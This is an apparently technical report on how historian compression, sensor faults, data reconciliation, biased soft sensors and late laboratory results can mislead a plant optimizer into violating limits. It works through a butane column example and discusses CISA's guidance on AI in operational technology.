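Much of the data used to build an optimizer comes from a historian, a database of plant readings that often stores only part of what it receives. First, the interface ignores changes within a set band, a step that the historian supplier AVEVA calls exception reporting. Then swinging-door compression discards readings that lie close enough to a straight line between stored ones. AVEVA's *CompDev, CompDevPercent, CompMax, and CompMin* (2024) recommends starting with a compression tolerance of 1 or 2% of a transmitter's range, or 0.5 to 1.0 degrees for a thermocouple.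 For a pressure transmitter with a 10-bar range, 1% is 0.1 bar. Fluctuations of 0.05 bar, which would show that the instrument is still in contact with the process, could be lost from the archive.

AVEVA recommends a maximum of 8 hours between stored values, but this does not guarantee a fresh value, because the archive only acts when new data arrives and does not check whether a signal has timed out. According to GE's *Determining Expected Value*, when no data arrives, the historian extends the last value forward, so the trend looks flat.

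Control Global's *When real time data that isn't real* describes engineers investigating a sudden flow reversal that had upset a compressor. They found flows and temperatures that seemed to ramp up or down in the seconds before the reversal. The historian stored data every 10 seconds and had drawn straight lines between the points. When the engineers requested only the stored values, the ramps disappeared.

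Interpolated historian values can similarly mislead a learned optimizer. If the historian has readings for 10:00 and 10:10, its interpolated value for 10:05 depends partly on the 10:10 reading. A model trained on that value uses future information that it will not have in live operation. OPC UA has flags that mark historical values as raw, calculated or interpolated, according to the OPC Foundation, so engineers can exclude the interpolated ones if the export keeps the flags.

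*The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah, 2004) reported that compressing three uncompressed flow signals from BP changed their means and reduced their variance. The researchers advised against using archived data for such analyses, which include building soft sensors, unless the historian had kept at least a third of the readings, and advised caution even then. In a separate archive from Celanese Canada, only 5 of 21 signals met that standard, and for the worst signal the historian had kept about 1 reading in 94. Thornhill and colleagues noted that newer historians were starting to store everything, and storage is much cheaper now, but the Control Global article suggests that old settings persist out of habit.

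Averages can hide bad data too. The defaults in the OPC Foundation's *4.2.1 General* treat an interval as good only if 100% of it is good, and as bad only if 100% of it is bad. An hour with 59 bad minutes and one good minute is therefore "uncertain" under the rules in the OPC Foundation's *5.4.3.2 StatusCode calculation*, and a program that rejects only bad averages would accept that hour's average. This matters for soft sensors because engineers often pair each laboratory result with a one-hour average.

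The optimizer may receive only a table with one number per signal per minute. Cognite's platform leaves out bad points by default, which produces gaps. If the program that builds the table fills each gap with the previous number, the table shows a steady, unmarked value where the DCS had marked the reading bad.

### Checks on individual signals

Software can also test the values themselves. According to Corbett's *Gross Error Detection* (2015), the systems that divide oil production among a field's owners normally alert users when data are missing, stuck or outside an expected range, although some of the thresholds can seem arbitrary.

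A range check is the simplest test. If the tray normally runs between 85°C and 100°C, engineers might accept anything from 60°C to 130°C. This catches a broken wire that sends the reading to the end of its scale, or a value in the wrong units. It does not catch a reading of 93.5°C when the tray is at 92°C. Tighter limits would not help much, because both temperatures are within the normal range. Tighter limits would also reject correct readings during an upset, when the operators most need them.

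A rate-of-change check rejects a reading that moves faster than the process could. With a limit of 2°C per minute, it catches a loose connection that makes the reading jump by 10°C. But if it compares each reading only with the one before, it flags the jump once and then accepts the wrong level indefinitely. It also misses slow drift, because a drift of 1.5°C over 90 days is about 0.0007°C per hour, far below any usable limit.

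A frozen-value check flags a signal that has stopped varying, and it is the only one of these three that can detect the butane column's plugged pressure line. It misses drift, because a drifting reading still varies. It also needs data from before the historian's filters, because filtering can make a healthy signal look frozen.

Comparing two instruments can catch drift if only one of them drifts, but it cannot show which one is wrong. With three instruments, software can use the middle reading, which limits the effect of one bad instrument. This fails if two share a fault. Suppose the column has three pressure transmitters, two of them on the same plugged tube. If the column is at 7.3 bar and the transmitters read 7.0, 7.0 and 7.3, the middle reading is 7.0. Software that rejects the odd one out would discard the only correct reading. Separate tubes, or instruments that work on different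 principles, give more protection than a third copy of the same device.

### Checking flows against a mass balance

Few plants can afford three instruments at every point, but the laws of physics provide some redundancy, because whatever enters a column must either leave it or accumulate inside. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) starts from the fact that measured flows should satisfy mass and energy balances in steady operation but generally do not, because of random errors and sometimes gross errors. A gross error, such as a bias, is too large to be ordinary scatter.

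Data reconciliation adjusts the measurements by the smallest weighted amounts that make them satisfy the balances. In symbols, it chooses the reconciled values *x* to

minimise Σ ((*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*) / *σᵢ*)², subject to *Ax* = 0.

Here *yᵢ* is a measurement, *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of its random error, and each row of *A* is one balance. Dividing by *σᵢ* gives the least precise instruments the largest adjustments.

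For the butane column, the balance is feed = butane + naphtha. Suppose that the true flows are 100, 20 and 80 tonnes per hour, and the standard deviations are 2, 1 and 2. The meters read 101, 20 and 72, because the naphtha meter has a fault. The imbalance is 101 − 20 − 72 = 9. Each meter absorbs a share of this in proportion to its variance, *σ*². The variances are 4, 1 and 4, which add up to 9, so the adjustments are 4, 1 and 4. The reconciled flows are:

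- feed: 101 − 4 = 97
- butane: 20 + 1 = 21
- naphtha: 72 + 4 = 76

The balance now closes, since 21 + 76 = 97. The naphtha error has fallen from 8 to 4, but the feed error has grown from 1 to 3, and the butane flow, which was exactly right, is now wrong. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) explains that reconciliation assumes there are no systematic errors, so any that exist bias the reconciled values. Engineers therefore need to find and remove gross errors before reconciling the data.

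The minimised sum, here (4/2)² + (1/1)² + (4/2)² = 9, serves as a test. If the meters had only random, normally distributed errors, the sum for one balance would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so something is probably wrong. But a single balance cannot identify the faulty meter. A feed meter that read too high or a butane meter that read too low could produce the same imbalance. Dividing each adjustment by its own standard deviation, rather than the meter's, doesn't distinguish them either, because the result is 3 for all three meters.

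A second naphtha meter at the tank settles the matter. Say that it has a standard deviation of 2 and reads 80. With four meters there are two balances, because the two naphtha meters should agree. The sum is now 11.6, well above the 5% limit of 5.99 for two balances. The software then leaves out one meter at a time and repeats the calculation:

| Meter left out | Sum for the other three | Below the limit of 3.84? |
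|---|---:|---|
| Feed | 8.0 | No |
| Butane | 8.0 | No |
| Naphtha at the column | 0.1 | Yes |
| Naphtha at the tank | 9.0 | No |

Removing the column's naphtha meter is the only removal that makes the other readings consistent, so the test flags it. Without that meter, the reconciled flows are 100.6, 20.1 and 80.4, all close to the true values.

This procedure assumes that only one meter is faulty, and it works because the fault is large. With the original three meters, a naphtha bias of 4 tonnes per hour, or 5% of the flow, would exceed the limit only about a quarter of the time. A lower limit would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. Even at the 5% significance level, a test run every minute on independent errors would raise about 72 false alarms a day with healthy meters. Averaging reduces random scatter without removing the bias, which makes the bias easier to detect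 but delays the alarm. The averages should come from the original readings rather than compressed data. Thornhill and colleagues warn that the shift in the mean caused by compression can look like evidence of a leak.

A mass balance misses meter errors that cancel out, such as when the feed and naphtha meters both read 4 tonnes per hour too high. It can also fail to close when the meters are accurate, because liquid is accumulating at the base of the column. Accumulation is more likely when an optimizer changes setpoints frequently, and engineers then need a balance that includes the change in level.

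The mass balance also does not address the butane column's main weakness, because it does not include the tray temperature. An energy balance around the whole column usually omits it too, since it uses the temperatures of the streams that enter and leave. Reconciliation can therefore make the flow data much more reliable while leaving the vapour pressure estimate 3 kPa too low.

Wastewater treatment shows why plants still want these checks. Sensors there work in harsh conditions, and Schoenenberger (2015) warns that uncorrected errors in the data can lead to the loss of the bacteria that remove ammonia. Maintenance and plausibility checks may make gross errors less frequent, but some are unavoidable, so Schoenenberger uses reconciliation to detect them and identify the faulty sensor.

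### Responses to a bad input

After a check flags an input, the optimizer needs a rule for what to do next, and each of the usual rules can create a new hazard.

The mildest response to a bad signal is to hold the last good value. This suits a brief loss of communication, but the held value becomes stale if the optimizer keeps changing setpoints. Suppose the true and estimated vapour pressures are both 58 kPa when the tray temperature measurement fails, and the soft sensor continues with the held temperature. The optimizer lowers the reboiler setpoint every 10 minutes, and each step raises the true vapour pressure by 0.5 kPa. The true vapour pressure reaches the 60 kPa limit after 40 minutes and 61 kPa after an hour, while the estimate stays at 58 kPa. A hold therefore needs a time limit shorter than the time in which the optimizer could use up the remaining margin.

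The optimizer could instead use a substitute, such as a tray temperature calculated from the tray above, or the output of a model trained to repair faulty inputs. This lets the estimate respond to the process again, but the relation between the two trays comes from past operation and may change as the optimizer changes the column's operating conditions. A substitute also reduces the redundancy available for checking other meters. If software replaces the faulty naphtha reading with feed minus butane, it gets 101 − 20 = 81, which is close to the true flow. The three-flow balance then closes whatever the feed and butane meters read, so it can no longer reveal a fault in either. The substitute should carry an "uncertain" status so that later programs do not treat it as a measurement.

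A third option is to drop the variable. The danger depends on the variable's role. If the optimizer drops one of several temperatures that it uses to predict steam consumption, its predictions may just get worse. If it drops the vapour pressure estimate, it also loses the limit on vapour pressure. Only the goal of saving steam remains, so the optimizer can lower the setpoint until it reaches some other limit. An optimizer that drops a variable with a safety or quality limit should also block moves toward that limit.

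Freezing all moves avoids this, but the plant keeps changing. A feed with more butane can push the vapour pressure over the limit at a fixed reboiler temperature, and a frozen optimizer will not correct it. Resuming moves when the signal recovers also needs care, because after several hours the optimizer's preferred setpoint may be far from the current one, and it may try to close the gap in one step.

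The last option is to return control to the DCS and the operators. The DCS will normally keep the last setpoint it received, so the column stays near the limit the optimizer drove it to. A safer handover would also move the setpoint to a preset value with more margin. That value needs separate analysis, because a hotter reboiler can raise the column's pressure. The operators also have to take over while one of their instruments is faulty, and they may have had little recent practice.

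For the butane column, a combination is probably best. The optimizer could hold the last value for a few minutes while blocking moves toward the limit, then hand control to the DCS at a preset, hotter reboiler temperature. This would waste some steam each time an instrument failed, and operators at a plant with unreliable instruments might be tempted to disable the fallback.

### Official guidance on AI in plant control

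*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, December 2025) is voluntary advice for operators of critical infrastructure, published jointly by nine security agencies from seven countries. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents, so it covers learned optimizers.

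CISA and its partners list poor data quality and model drift among the risks. Their comments on quality mostly concern training data, and they warn that it is hard to collect good sensor data across a large site and to capture rare, safety-related cases. For live use, they advise operators to log and monitor the AI system's inputs and outputs, and their example of an audit trail includes timestamps. They also suggest that staff learn to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. However, they set no maximum age for an input and do not specify what an AI system should do with an uncertain status. A plant could log every input as advised and still record the time a laboratory result arrived instead of the time someone took the sample.

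CISA is more specific about fallbacks. It advises plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits, and to include the system's new failure states in their safety procedures. It also advises them to test first on separate equipment and later on realistic systems that include actual control hardware. These measures are sensible, but a threshold on outputs alone would not catch the butane column's problem, because the optimizer's setpoints are ordinary and only a little lower each time. They are wrong only because of the true vapour pressure, so the threshold has to apply to the inputs as well.

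CISA also advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. That advice applies to an optimizer that writes its own setpoints. An operator who approves each move could catch an odd one, but needs independent information. If the operator's screen shows the same 57 kPa estimate, the next cut in steam will look reasonable.

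Standards for this kind of system were still incomplete when the guidance appeared. CISA says international technical standards for AI are broadly aimed at ordinary information technology, and warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for operational technology. It advises plants to judge for themselves how far the AI standards apply, and to keep checking because the standards are changing quickly.

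## How a measurement error becomes a setpoint error

A tray thermocouple that reads 2°C too high can pass range, rate-of-change and frozen-value checks and keep a good status. An optimizer that runs the plant at a limit turns this small error into a lasting violation of that limit.

### From the reading into the plant

Suppose the naphtha's vapour pressure is 60 kPa when the tray is at 92°C and rises by 1.5 kPa for each degree the tray cools. (The earlier drift scenario used slightly different numbers.) The soft sensor models this relation exactly, so its only error comes from the temperature reading it receives. The optimizer lowers the reboiler setpoint until the estimate reaches the 60 kPa limit.

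| | Before the optimizer moves | After it stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| True tray temperature | 92°C | 90°C |
| Thermocouple reading | 94°C | 92°C |
| True vapour pressure | 60 kPa | 63 kPa |
| Estimated vapour pressure | 57 kPa | 60 kPa |

Before control acts, the column is within its limit and the reading is odd. After it acts, the operators' screen shows 92°C and 60 kPa, as it would for a healthy column at its limit, but the naphtha is 3 kPa over because control has adjusted the column to fit the faulty reading.

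Govatsmark and Skogestad's *Selection of Controlled Variables and Robust Setpoints* divides the difference between a variable's actual value and its setpoint into two parts. The control error is the reading minus the setpoint, and the measurement error is the actual value minus the reading. Most controllers include integral action, which keeps adjusting the process as long as any control error remains. Integral action does not correct the measurement error, which remains in full even when the loop is perfectly tuned.

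*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a device that uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Adding 2 A to the current reading made the controller bring the reading back to its target, which left the real current 2 A too low. Hydrogen output is proportional to the current, so production fell while the display showed the target.

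In *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, Chahine and Noura (2026) used a year of simulated data from a building's air-handling unit, with errors of 2 and 4°C in the supply-air temperature readings. The controller masked these errors by moving the cooling valve, which kept the faulty sensor's readings in their usual range. An energy balance on the air entering the unit separated faulty days from healthy ones no better than chance.

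The fault did change how the sensor readings moved together. The correlation between the supply-air temperature and the upstream mixed-air temperature was −0.33 without a fault, −0.74 when the sensor read 2°C high, and +0.86 when it read 2°C low. In the butane column, the corresponding clues would be a lower steam flow and more naphtha for the same feed. But the plant bought the optimizer to reduce steam flow, so staff could easily mistake that symptom for a success.

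### Holding a plant at an estimated limit

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *y* be the true value of the limited quantity, *L* its limit, *b* the back-off and *e* the error in the estimate, meaning the estimate minus the true value. The optimizer moves the plant until the estimate, *y* + *e*, equals *L* − *b*. The true value is then

*y* = *L* − *b* − *e*.

The plant exceeds its limit whenever the estimate is too low by more than the back-off. To first order, the error in the estimate is

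*e* ≈ Σ *gᵢδᵢ* + *ε*,

where *δᵢ* is the error in input *i*, *gᵢ* is the change in the estimate per unit of that input, and *ε* is the error the soft sensor would make with perfect inputs. For the butane column, *e* = −1.5 × 2 = −3 kPa, and with no back-off *y* = 63 kPa. Errors in several inputs can add up or cancel. If the estimate also rises by 10 kPa per bar of column pressure and the pressure transmitter reads 0.3 bar low, *e* becomes −6 kPa and the true value reaches 66.

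The size of the setpoint error depends on how strongly the plant responds to the setpoint. If the vapour pressure changes by 1.5 kPa per degree of reboiler temperature, a 3 kPa measurement error leads the optimizer to set the reboiler 2°C too low. If it changes by only 0.5 kPa per degree, the same error makes the setpoint 6°C too low, which may disturb other parts of the column.

The *e* in the formula is the error where the optimizer stops, which can be larger than the error where it started. Suppose the true vapour pressure rises by 2 kPa for each degree the tray cools, while the soft sensor still uses 1.5. The estimate climbs from 57 to 60 kPa as before, but the true value climbs from 60 to 64, so the error grows from 3 to 4 kPa.

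These formulas apply only when the limit is what stops the optimizer, which Skogestad calls an active limit. If another limit stops the optimizer at a true vapour pressure of 55 kPa, an estimate that is 3 kPa low does no harm. Errors also matter less at an optimum between limits, where the cost curve is flat. The loss there grows roughly with the square of the setpoint error, so a small error causes very little loss. At an active limit, every kilopascal of error appears in the product. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (2026), a study of a simulated building, likewise treats the importance of a sensor fault as dependent on the particular controller and its objective.

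### The optimizer's curse

Estimates that are right on average can also mislead an optimizer. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the choice of whichever of several options has the highest estimated value. That option is more likely than the others to have a large overestimate, so on average its actual value is lower than its estimate.

Suppose ten setpoints would each save exactly 5% of the steam, and the optimizer's estimates of the savings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1%. The optimizer picks the setpoint with the highest estimate, whose error averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the predicted saving averages about 6.5% while the actual saving is 5%. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a table from the original paper that gives an average error of 0.56 standard deviations for two options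 and 1.03 for four. The average then rises slowly, to about 2.5 for a hundred options and 3.2 for a thousand. A search over thousands of setpoints overestimates the saving by less than these figures suggest, because neighbouring setpoints share most of their errors.

Ten equal options are the worst case. If one option is clearly best, the optimizer usually picks it and its estimate is right on average, but the options have to differ by a lot for this to happen. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the effect for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 they first printed, and it falls to 0.07 only when the options are three standard deviations apart. Near a good operating point, many setpoints probably differ by less than three standard deviations.

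The same selection happens with limits. Suppose the vapour pressure limit is 60 kPa, and ten combinations of column pressure and reboiler temperature use equal steam and all give a true vapour pressure of 60 kPa. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 kPa, the lowest of the ten averages about 58.5 kPa. An optimizer that picks that combination appears to have 1.5 kPa of room to cut steam. If it uses that room and the error stays the same, the true vapour pressure rises to 61.5 kPa.

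A constant sensor bias does not cause this effect because it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. A thermocouple that reads 2°C high, for example, lowers all ten estimates by 3 kPa. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, makes the same point about rankings of AI models, noting that a bias can change the winner only if it favours particular models. A constant bias is still dangerous because it shifts all the estimates relative to the fixed 60 kPa limit. Errors that vary with the setpoint also favour the options that look better than they are.

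How long a setpoint looks better than it is depends on the source of the error. Instrument noise changes every minute, so a setpoint that looked good by luck soon looks ordinary. An error in the fitted model is the same each time the optimizer evaluates that setpoint, so the optimizer can keep choosing it until new data correct the model.

Good test results do not rule out such errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above the level from random assignment. A standard method, which uses a fitted model both to choose the assignments and to predict their results, produced estimated gains of around 60%. False gains persisted even when the models were accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, and when separate data were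 used to choose the assignments and to evaluate them.

One cause they identify is regularization, a common technique that keeps a model from fitting noise by pulling its estimates toward zero or another default where data are scarce. The resulting bias is small on past data but can become large when a new policy makes different choices. A soft sensor fitted to vapour pressures between 50 and 56 kPa could have the same problem. If regularization flattens its slope, the sensor will underestimate vapour pressure when the tray is cooler, and an optimizer that saves steam will cool the tray. The comparison is imperfect because a plant later gets measurements that can show the prediction was wrong, such as the delayed laboratory results on the butane column.

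### What tightly controlled data leave out

Plant history is a poor source for learning how the column responds to temperature, because controllers and operators have kept the temperature steady for years. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, warn that an input that hardly varies has no predictive power.

Suppose the true slope is −1.5 kPa per degree and engineers estimate it from 100 laboratory results with a random scatter of 1 kPa. The standard error of the slope is roughly the scatter divided by the square root of the number of results and by the standard deviation of the tray temperature. If the temperature has a standard deviation of 2°C, the standard error is 1 / (10 × 2) = 0.05 kPa per degree. If a tight loop keeps that standard deviation to 0.2°C, the standard error is 0.5 kPa per degree, and the estimate could easily fall anywhere from about −0.5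 to −2.5.

Such a soft sensor can still score well on historical data, because the temperature barely changes in that data and the slope has little effect on the estimate. Its error appears only when the optimizer changes the column's operating point. Suppose the fitted slope is −0.75 kPa/°C and the soft sensor is correct at 56 kPa. To raise the estimate by 4 kPa, the optimizer has to cool the tray by 5.3°C, which raises the true vapour pressure by 8 kPa, to 64 kPa.

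Feedback can even reverse the apparent effect of an input. Siang and colleagues retell an example by MacGregor and colleagues about reflux, the condensed liquid that a column returns to its top. More reflux makes the top product purer, but the controller and the operators add reflux when purity falls, so the records show high reflux alongside low purity. A naive model trained on those records would predict that adding reflux lowers purity.

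On the butane column, operators add steam when a laboratory result shows too much butane. A model could therefore learn that more steam goes with a higher vapour pressure. An optimizer using that model would predict that each cut in steam both saves money and lowers the vapour pressure, so the limit on predicted vapour pressure would never stop it from cutting steam further.

More data of the same kind may not solve this. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) shows that feedback can prevent engineers from determining a process's parameters uniquely, even when data recorded without feedback would be enough. Whether this happens depends on what they know about the controller and which inputs they can vary. In an experiment in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), a simulated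 robot's input mostly followed the feedback rule when the target barely moved. Models fitted directly to those data passed a test with the controller running but failed badly without it. When the researchers moved the target more, these models performed as well as those from the better methods.

The usual remedy in a plant is a step test, in which engineers change a setpoint and record the response. Siang and colleagues advise planning these tests carefully to limit the disturbance to production. For the butane column, the most useful data would come from cool trays near the limit, so the plant would need extra laboratory samples during the test and somewhere to send naphtha that fails the specification.

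### Margins for noise and for drift

To set the back-off, Govatsmark and Skogestad subtract the largest expected error from a maximum limit. If the pressure must stay below 10 bar and the reading can be wrong by 0.2 bar, they hold it at 9.8. A second approach accepts a small probability of a violation. *On Disturbance-Aware Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning* (2025) uses the standard formula to keep a simulated car inside its track:

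*b* = *z* × *σ*.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the error and *z* depends on the chosen probability. For a 99% chance of staying within the limit, *z* is 2.33 if the errors are normally distributed.

The variances of independent errors add. Suppose random temperature errors have a standard deviation of 0.4°C, which contributes 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 kPa. If the soft sensor's own scatter is 0.8 kPa, then *σ* = √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 kPa. The back-off is 2.3 kPa, so the optimizer should stop when the estimate reaches 57.7 kPa.

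A drift of 2°C makes the estimate 3 kPa too low, which is more than this margin covers. The true vapour pressure then averages 60.7 kPa when the estimate is 57.7 kPa, and the chance of being over the limit at a given moment rises from 1% to about 75%. If the drift builds up evenly over a year, it uses up the margin in just over nine months.

Averaging reduces noise but leaves drift unchanged. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (2013) uses the usual rule that the bound on normally distributed noise shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. If the plant averages 16 independent temperature readings, the noise they contribute falls from 0.6 to 0.15 kPa, *σ* falls to 0.81 and the 99% margin falls to 1.9 kPa. An engineer who uses the smaller margin to run closer to the limit makes the plant more vulnerable to drift. With the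 same 2°C drift, the chance of exceeding the limit is now about 91%.

A safer margin adds the noise allowance to the largest drift expected between calibrations. Here the total is 2.3 + 3 = 5.3 kPa, so the optimizer would have to hold the estimate at 54.7 kPa. This would use more steam all year to guard against an error that may be present for only part of the year. In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), a safety margin (back-off) helped to enforce the limits but often kept the process from approaching its best permitted output. More frequent calibration may therefore cost less than a larger margin.

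Plants can also adjust the margin as conditions change. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025), which studies continuous antibody production, recommends balancing the cost of violations against the cost of running too far from the optimum. But software can learn only from the violations in its data. If it counts violations with the drifting soft sensor, it will find none on the butane column and may shrink the margin further.

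### What contains the error

Plants have other protections between an optimizer's mistake and an accident, and each works against some errors.

Lower-level control loops limit the effect of brief setpoint errors, but they offer no protection against a wrong setpoint that lasts for hours. If a bad reading changes the reboiler temperature setpoint for one minute and the temperature loop has a time constant of 10 minutes, the temperature moves only about 10% of the way to the wrong setpoint before the correct one returns. The loops also correct disturbances such as a drop in steam pressure.

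A basic control loop can also use the same faulty instrument as the optimizer. Process Worldwide's *Temperature Control* describes a debutanizer whose controller adjusts the reboiler's steam based on the pressure-compensated temperature of a tray near the bottom. If the tray's thermocouple read 2°C high, the basic loop would cool the tray by 2°C, and the naphtha would reach 63 kPa without any action by the optimizer.

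One way to limit the optimizer is a rate limit, which restricts the size of each move. At 0.2°C every 10 minutes, the optimizer still makes the full 2°C error in about 100 minutes, so a rate limit contains the error only if someone or something detects it within that time. On the butane column, laboratory results can be 16 hours old, so nobody would detect the error in time.

A range limit restricts how far the optimizer can move a setpoint from a reference value. If a reliable laboratory result has confirmed the reference setpoint, and the optimizer may go no more than 0.5°C below it, the optimizer can add at most about 0.75 kPa to the vapour pressure, whatever the cause of the bad estimate. The range limit fails if the feed changes, because a feed with more butane can exceed the vapour pressure limit even at the reference setpoint. It also fails if the software resets the reference to the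 current setpoint every day without a new check, because the optimizer can then go down another 0.5°C each day. A narrow range also limits the savings, so plant staff have a reason to widen it.

An alarm can stop an error of any duration, but only if it is independent of the faulty measurement. A low-temperature alarm on the faulty thermocouple does not sound because the reading is a normal 92°C, and neither does a high alarm on the soft sensor, which reads 60 kPa. A separate vapour pressure analyser would catch the error with its alarm set at 61 kPa, but not at 65 kPa. The alarm also has to lead to action, either by an operator or by logic that moves the setpoint back.

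Software that compares many sensors is a cheaper alternative. It looks for the changed relations between readings that a masked fault leaves behind. In Chahine and Noura's simulations, such a check flagged 83% of the days on which the supply-air sensor read 2°C high and none of the healthy days. For errors of 2°C in either direction, however, it ranked a neighbouring sensor as the most suspicious, so a technician might have recalibrated the wrong one. The tests did not include gradual drift, and the model had a fault-free period to learn from. If a plant's thermocouple were already drifting during that period, the model would learn the faulty relation as normal.

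Govatsmark and Skogestad rely on the safety system to handle rare errors that are too large for any reasonable margin to cover. This makes sense for a vessel's pressure, because a separate transmitter can measure it and a trip can act within seconds. On the butane column, the safety system has no separate measurement of the vapour pressure unless the plant installs an analyser.

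## Late laboratory results and the correction of soft sensors

The laboratory result is the only independent check on the butane column's soft sensor, and it can reveal a 3 kPa error that does not show on the control room's screens. But the result arrives late, and the correction based on it can be wrong.

### From the sampling point to the soft sensor

An operator draws a naphtha sample, labels it and takes it to the laboratory, where it waits in a queue. A technician tests it and enters the result in the laboratory's database, which passes the result to the plant historian. Software then compares the result with the soft sensor's estimate for the time of sampling and corrects the sensor.

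In *Practical Challenges In Developing Data-Driven Soft Sensors For Quality Prediction*, Liu, Srinivasan and SelvaGuru (2008) describe a neural-network soft sensor they built for a crude oil column at a Singapore refinery. It estimated the temperature at which 90% of a product sample has boiled off. Laboratory results typically came every 8 hours. Staff entered them by hand, and they reached the historian one to several hours after sampling. An analyser measured the same property every 30 to 40 minutes, but its readings differed from the laboratory results by as much as 10°C, and the refinery needed an accuracy of 3°C. Only about 10% of two years of data passed the range checks and showed good agreement between the analyser and the laboratory.

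Engineers need the sampling time to match a laboratory result to the right estimate, but laboratory databases often record the scheduled time instead of the actual one. King considers this less serious when engineers build a soft sensor, because they use many records and the timing errors average out close to zero. But a correction may rest on a single result, so the timing error in that result does not average out.

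If the vapour pressure is changing by *r* kPa per hour and the two times differ by *h* hours, the comparison contains a false difference of *r* × *h* kPa. In the earlier scenario of the late sample, the vapour pressure fell by 4 kPa in 90 minutes, which produced a false difference of 4 kPa. A 90-minute gap adds no false difference when the vapour pressure is steady.

The worst mistake is to compare a laboratory result with the soft sensor's estimate at the time the result arrives, instead of the estimate at the time of sampling. Suppose the true and estimated vapour pressures are both 57 kPa at sampling, and the optimizer raises both to 60 over the next four hours. The laboratory then correctly reports 57 for the sample. Software that compares this with the current estimate of 60 calculates that the soft sensor reads 3 kPa too high and lowers the estimate. The vapour pressure now appears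 further below its limit than it is, so the optimizer can cut more steam. If it does so before the next result arrives, the same mistake lowers the estimate again.

### The bias update

The usual correction adds a bias to the soft sensor's output and adjusts it after each result:

new bias = old bias + *K* × (laboratory result − corrected estimate at sampling time).

The gain *K* is the fraction of the difference between the laboratory result and the estimate that the software corrects at once. With *K* = 1, the corrected estimate matches the latest result. King gives 0.35 as a typical value. Because laboratory results also contain errors, this lower gain spreads the correction over several results.

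The "corrected estimate at sampling time" has to include any correction made after sampling. Suppose the laboratory has a backlog, and two samples taken before any correction both show that the estimate is 3 kPa too low. With *K* = 1, the first result adds 3 kPa. If the software compares the second result with the original estimate from sampling time, it adds another 3 kPa, which makes the estimate 3 kPa too high. King therefore applies each correction retrospectively to the stored estimates.

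The butane column shows how slowly this works. Suppose a technician changes the temperature transmitter just after an operator has taken a sample, and the new transmitter reads 2°C too high. The estimate drops 3 kPa below the true value. The next sample comes 12 hours later and its result after 16 hours. The optimizer holds the corrected estimate at 60 kPa, with no back-off, and *K* is 0.35. After *n* results the software has corrected 1 − 0.65ⁿ of the error:

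| Result | Hours after the fault | Share of error corrected | True vapour pressure once the column settles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16 | 35% | 62.0 kPa |
| 2 | 28 | 58% | 61.3 kPa |
| 3 | 40 | 73% | 60.8 kPa |
| 4 | 52 | 82% | 60.5 kPa |
| 5 | 64 | 88% | 60.3 kPa |
| 6 | 76 | 92% | 60.2 kPa |

With a rate limit of 0.2°C every 10 minutes, the optimizer can make 96 moves in the 16 hours before the first of these results and lower the reboiler setpoint by 19.2°C. In this case it stops after lowering the setpoint by 2°C, which takes 100 minutes. The column then sends naphtha at 63 kPa to the tank for more than 14 hours before a result shows it. If the tray temperature reading were frozen, the optimizer could lower the setpoint by the full 19.2°C unless another limit stopped it.

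A bias update also assumes that the error is the same at every operating point. Quelhas and Pinto, in *Soft sensor models*, show that a single added correction stays accurate only if the effect missing from the model is additive. A soft sensor with the wrong temperature slope does not meet this condition. A bias update can make its estimate match the past sample, but a new error appears when the optimizer next changes the temperature.

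### The cost in random error

Each correction also copies some of the random error in the laboratory result, and in the estimate it was compared with, into all later estimates. The size of this cost follows from the formula. Let *d* be the difference between a laboratory result and the raw estimate, before any bias. Suppose successive differences are independent and have the same variance, *σ*². The bias is then a weighted sum of all past differences, with weight *K* on the latest, *K*(1 − *K*) on the one before, *K*(1 − *K*)² on the one before that, and so on. Its variance is *σ*² times the sum of the squared weights:

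*K*² / (1 − (1 − *K*)²) = *K* / (2 − *K*).

The next laboratory result will differ from the corrected estimate by its own *d* minus this bias. The two are independent, so their variances add:

*σ*² × (1 + *K* / (2 − *K*)) = *σ*² × 2 / (2 − *K*).

King gives a smaller factor, 1 + *K*², which includes the error from the latest result but not the errors that earlier results left in the bias.

| *K* | King's factor | Factor with all past results | Increase in standard deviation |
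|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.35 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 41% |

The factors agree at *K* = 1 because a full update discards all earlier results. Quelhas and Pinto found that updating doubles the variance of the error in this case. They also derive a factor of the form 1 + *K*² for partial updates, which is exact in their scheme because they add a fraction of the latest difference and keep nothing from earlier ones. But that scheme never removes a constant error completely. With their suggested weight of ½, half of a 3 kPa error would remain however many results arrived.

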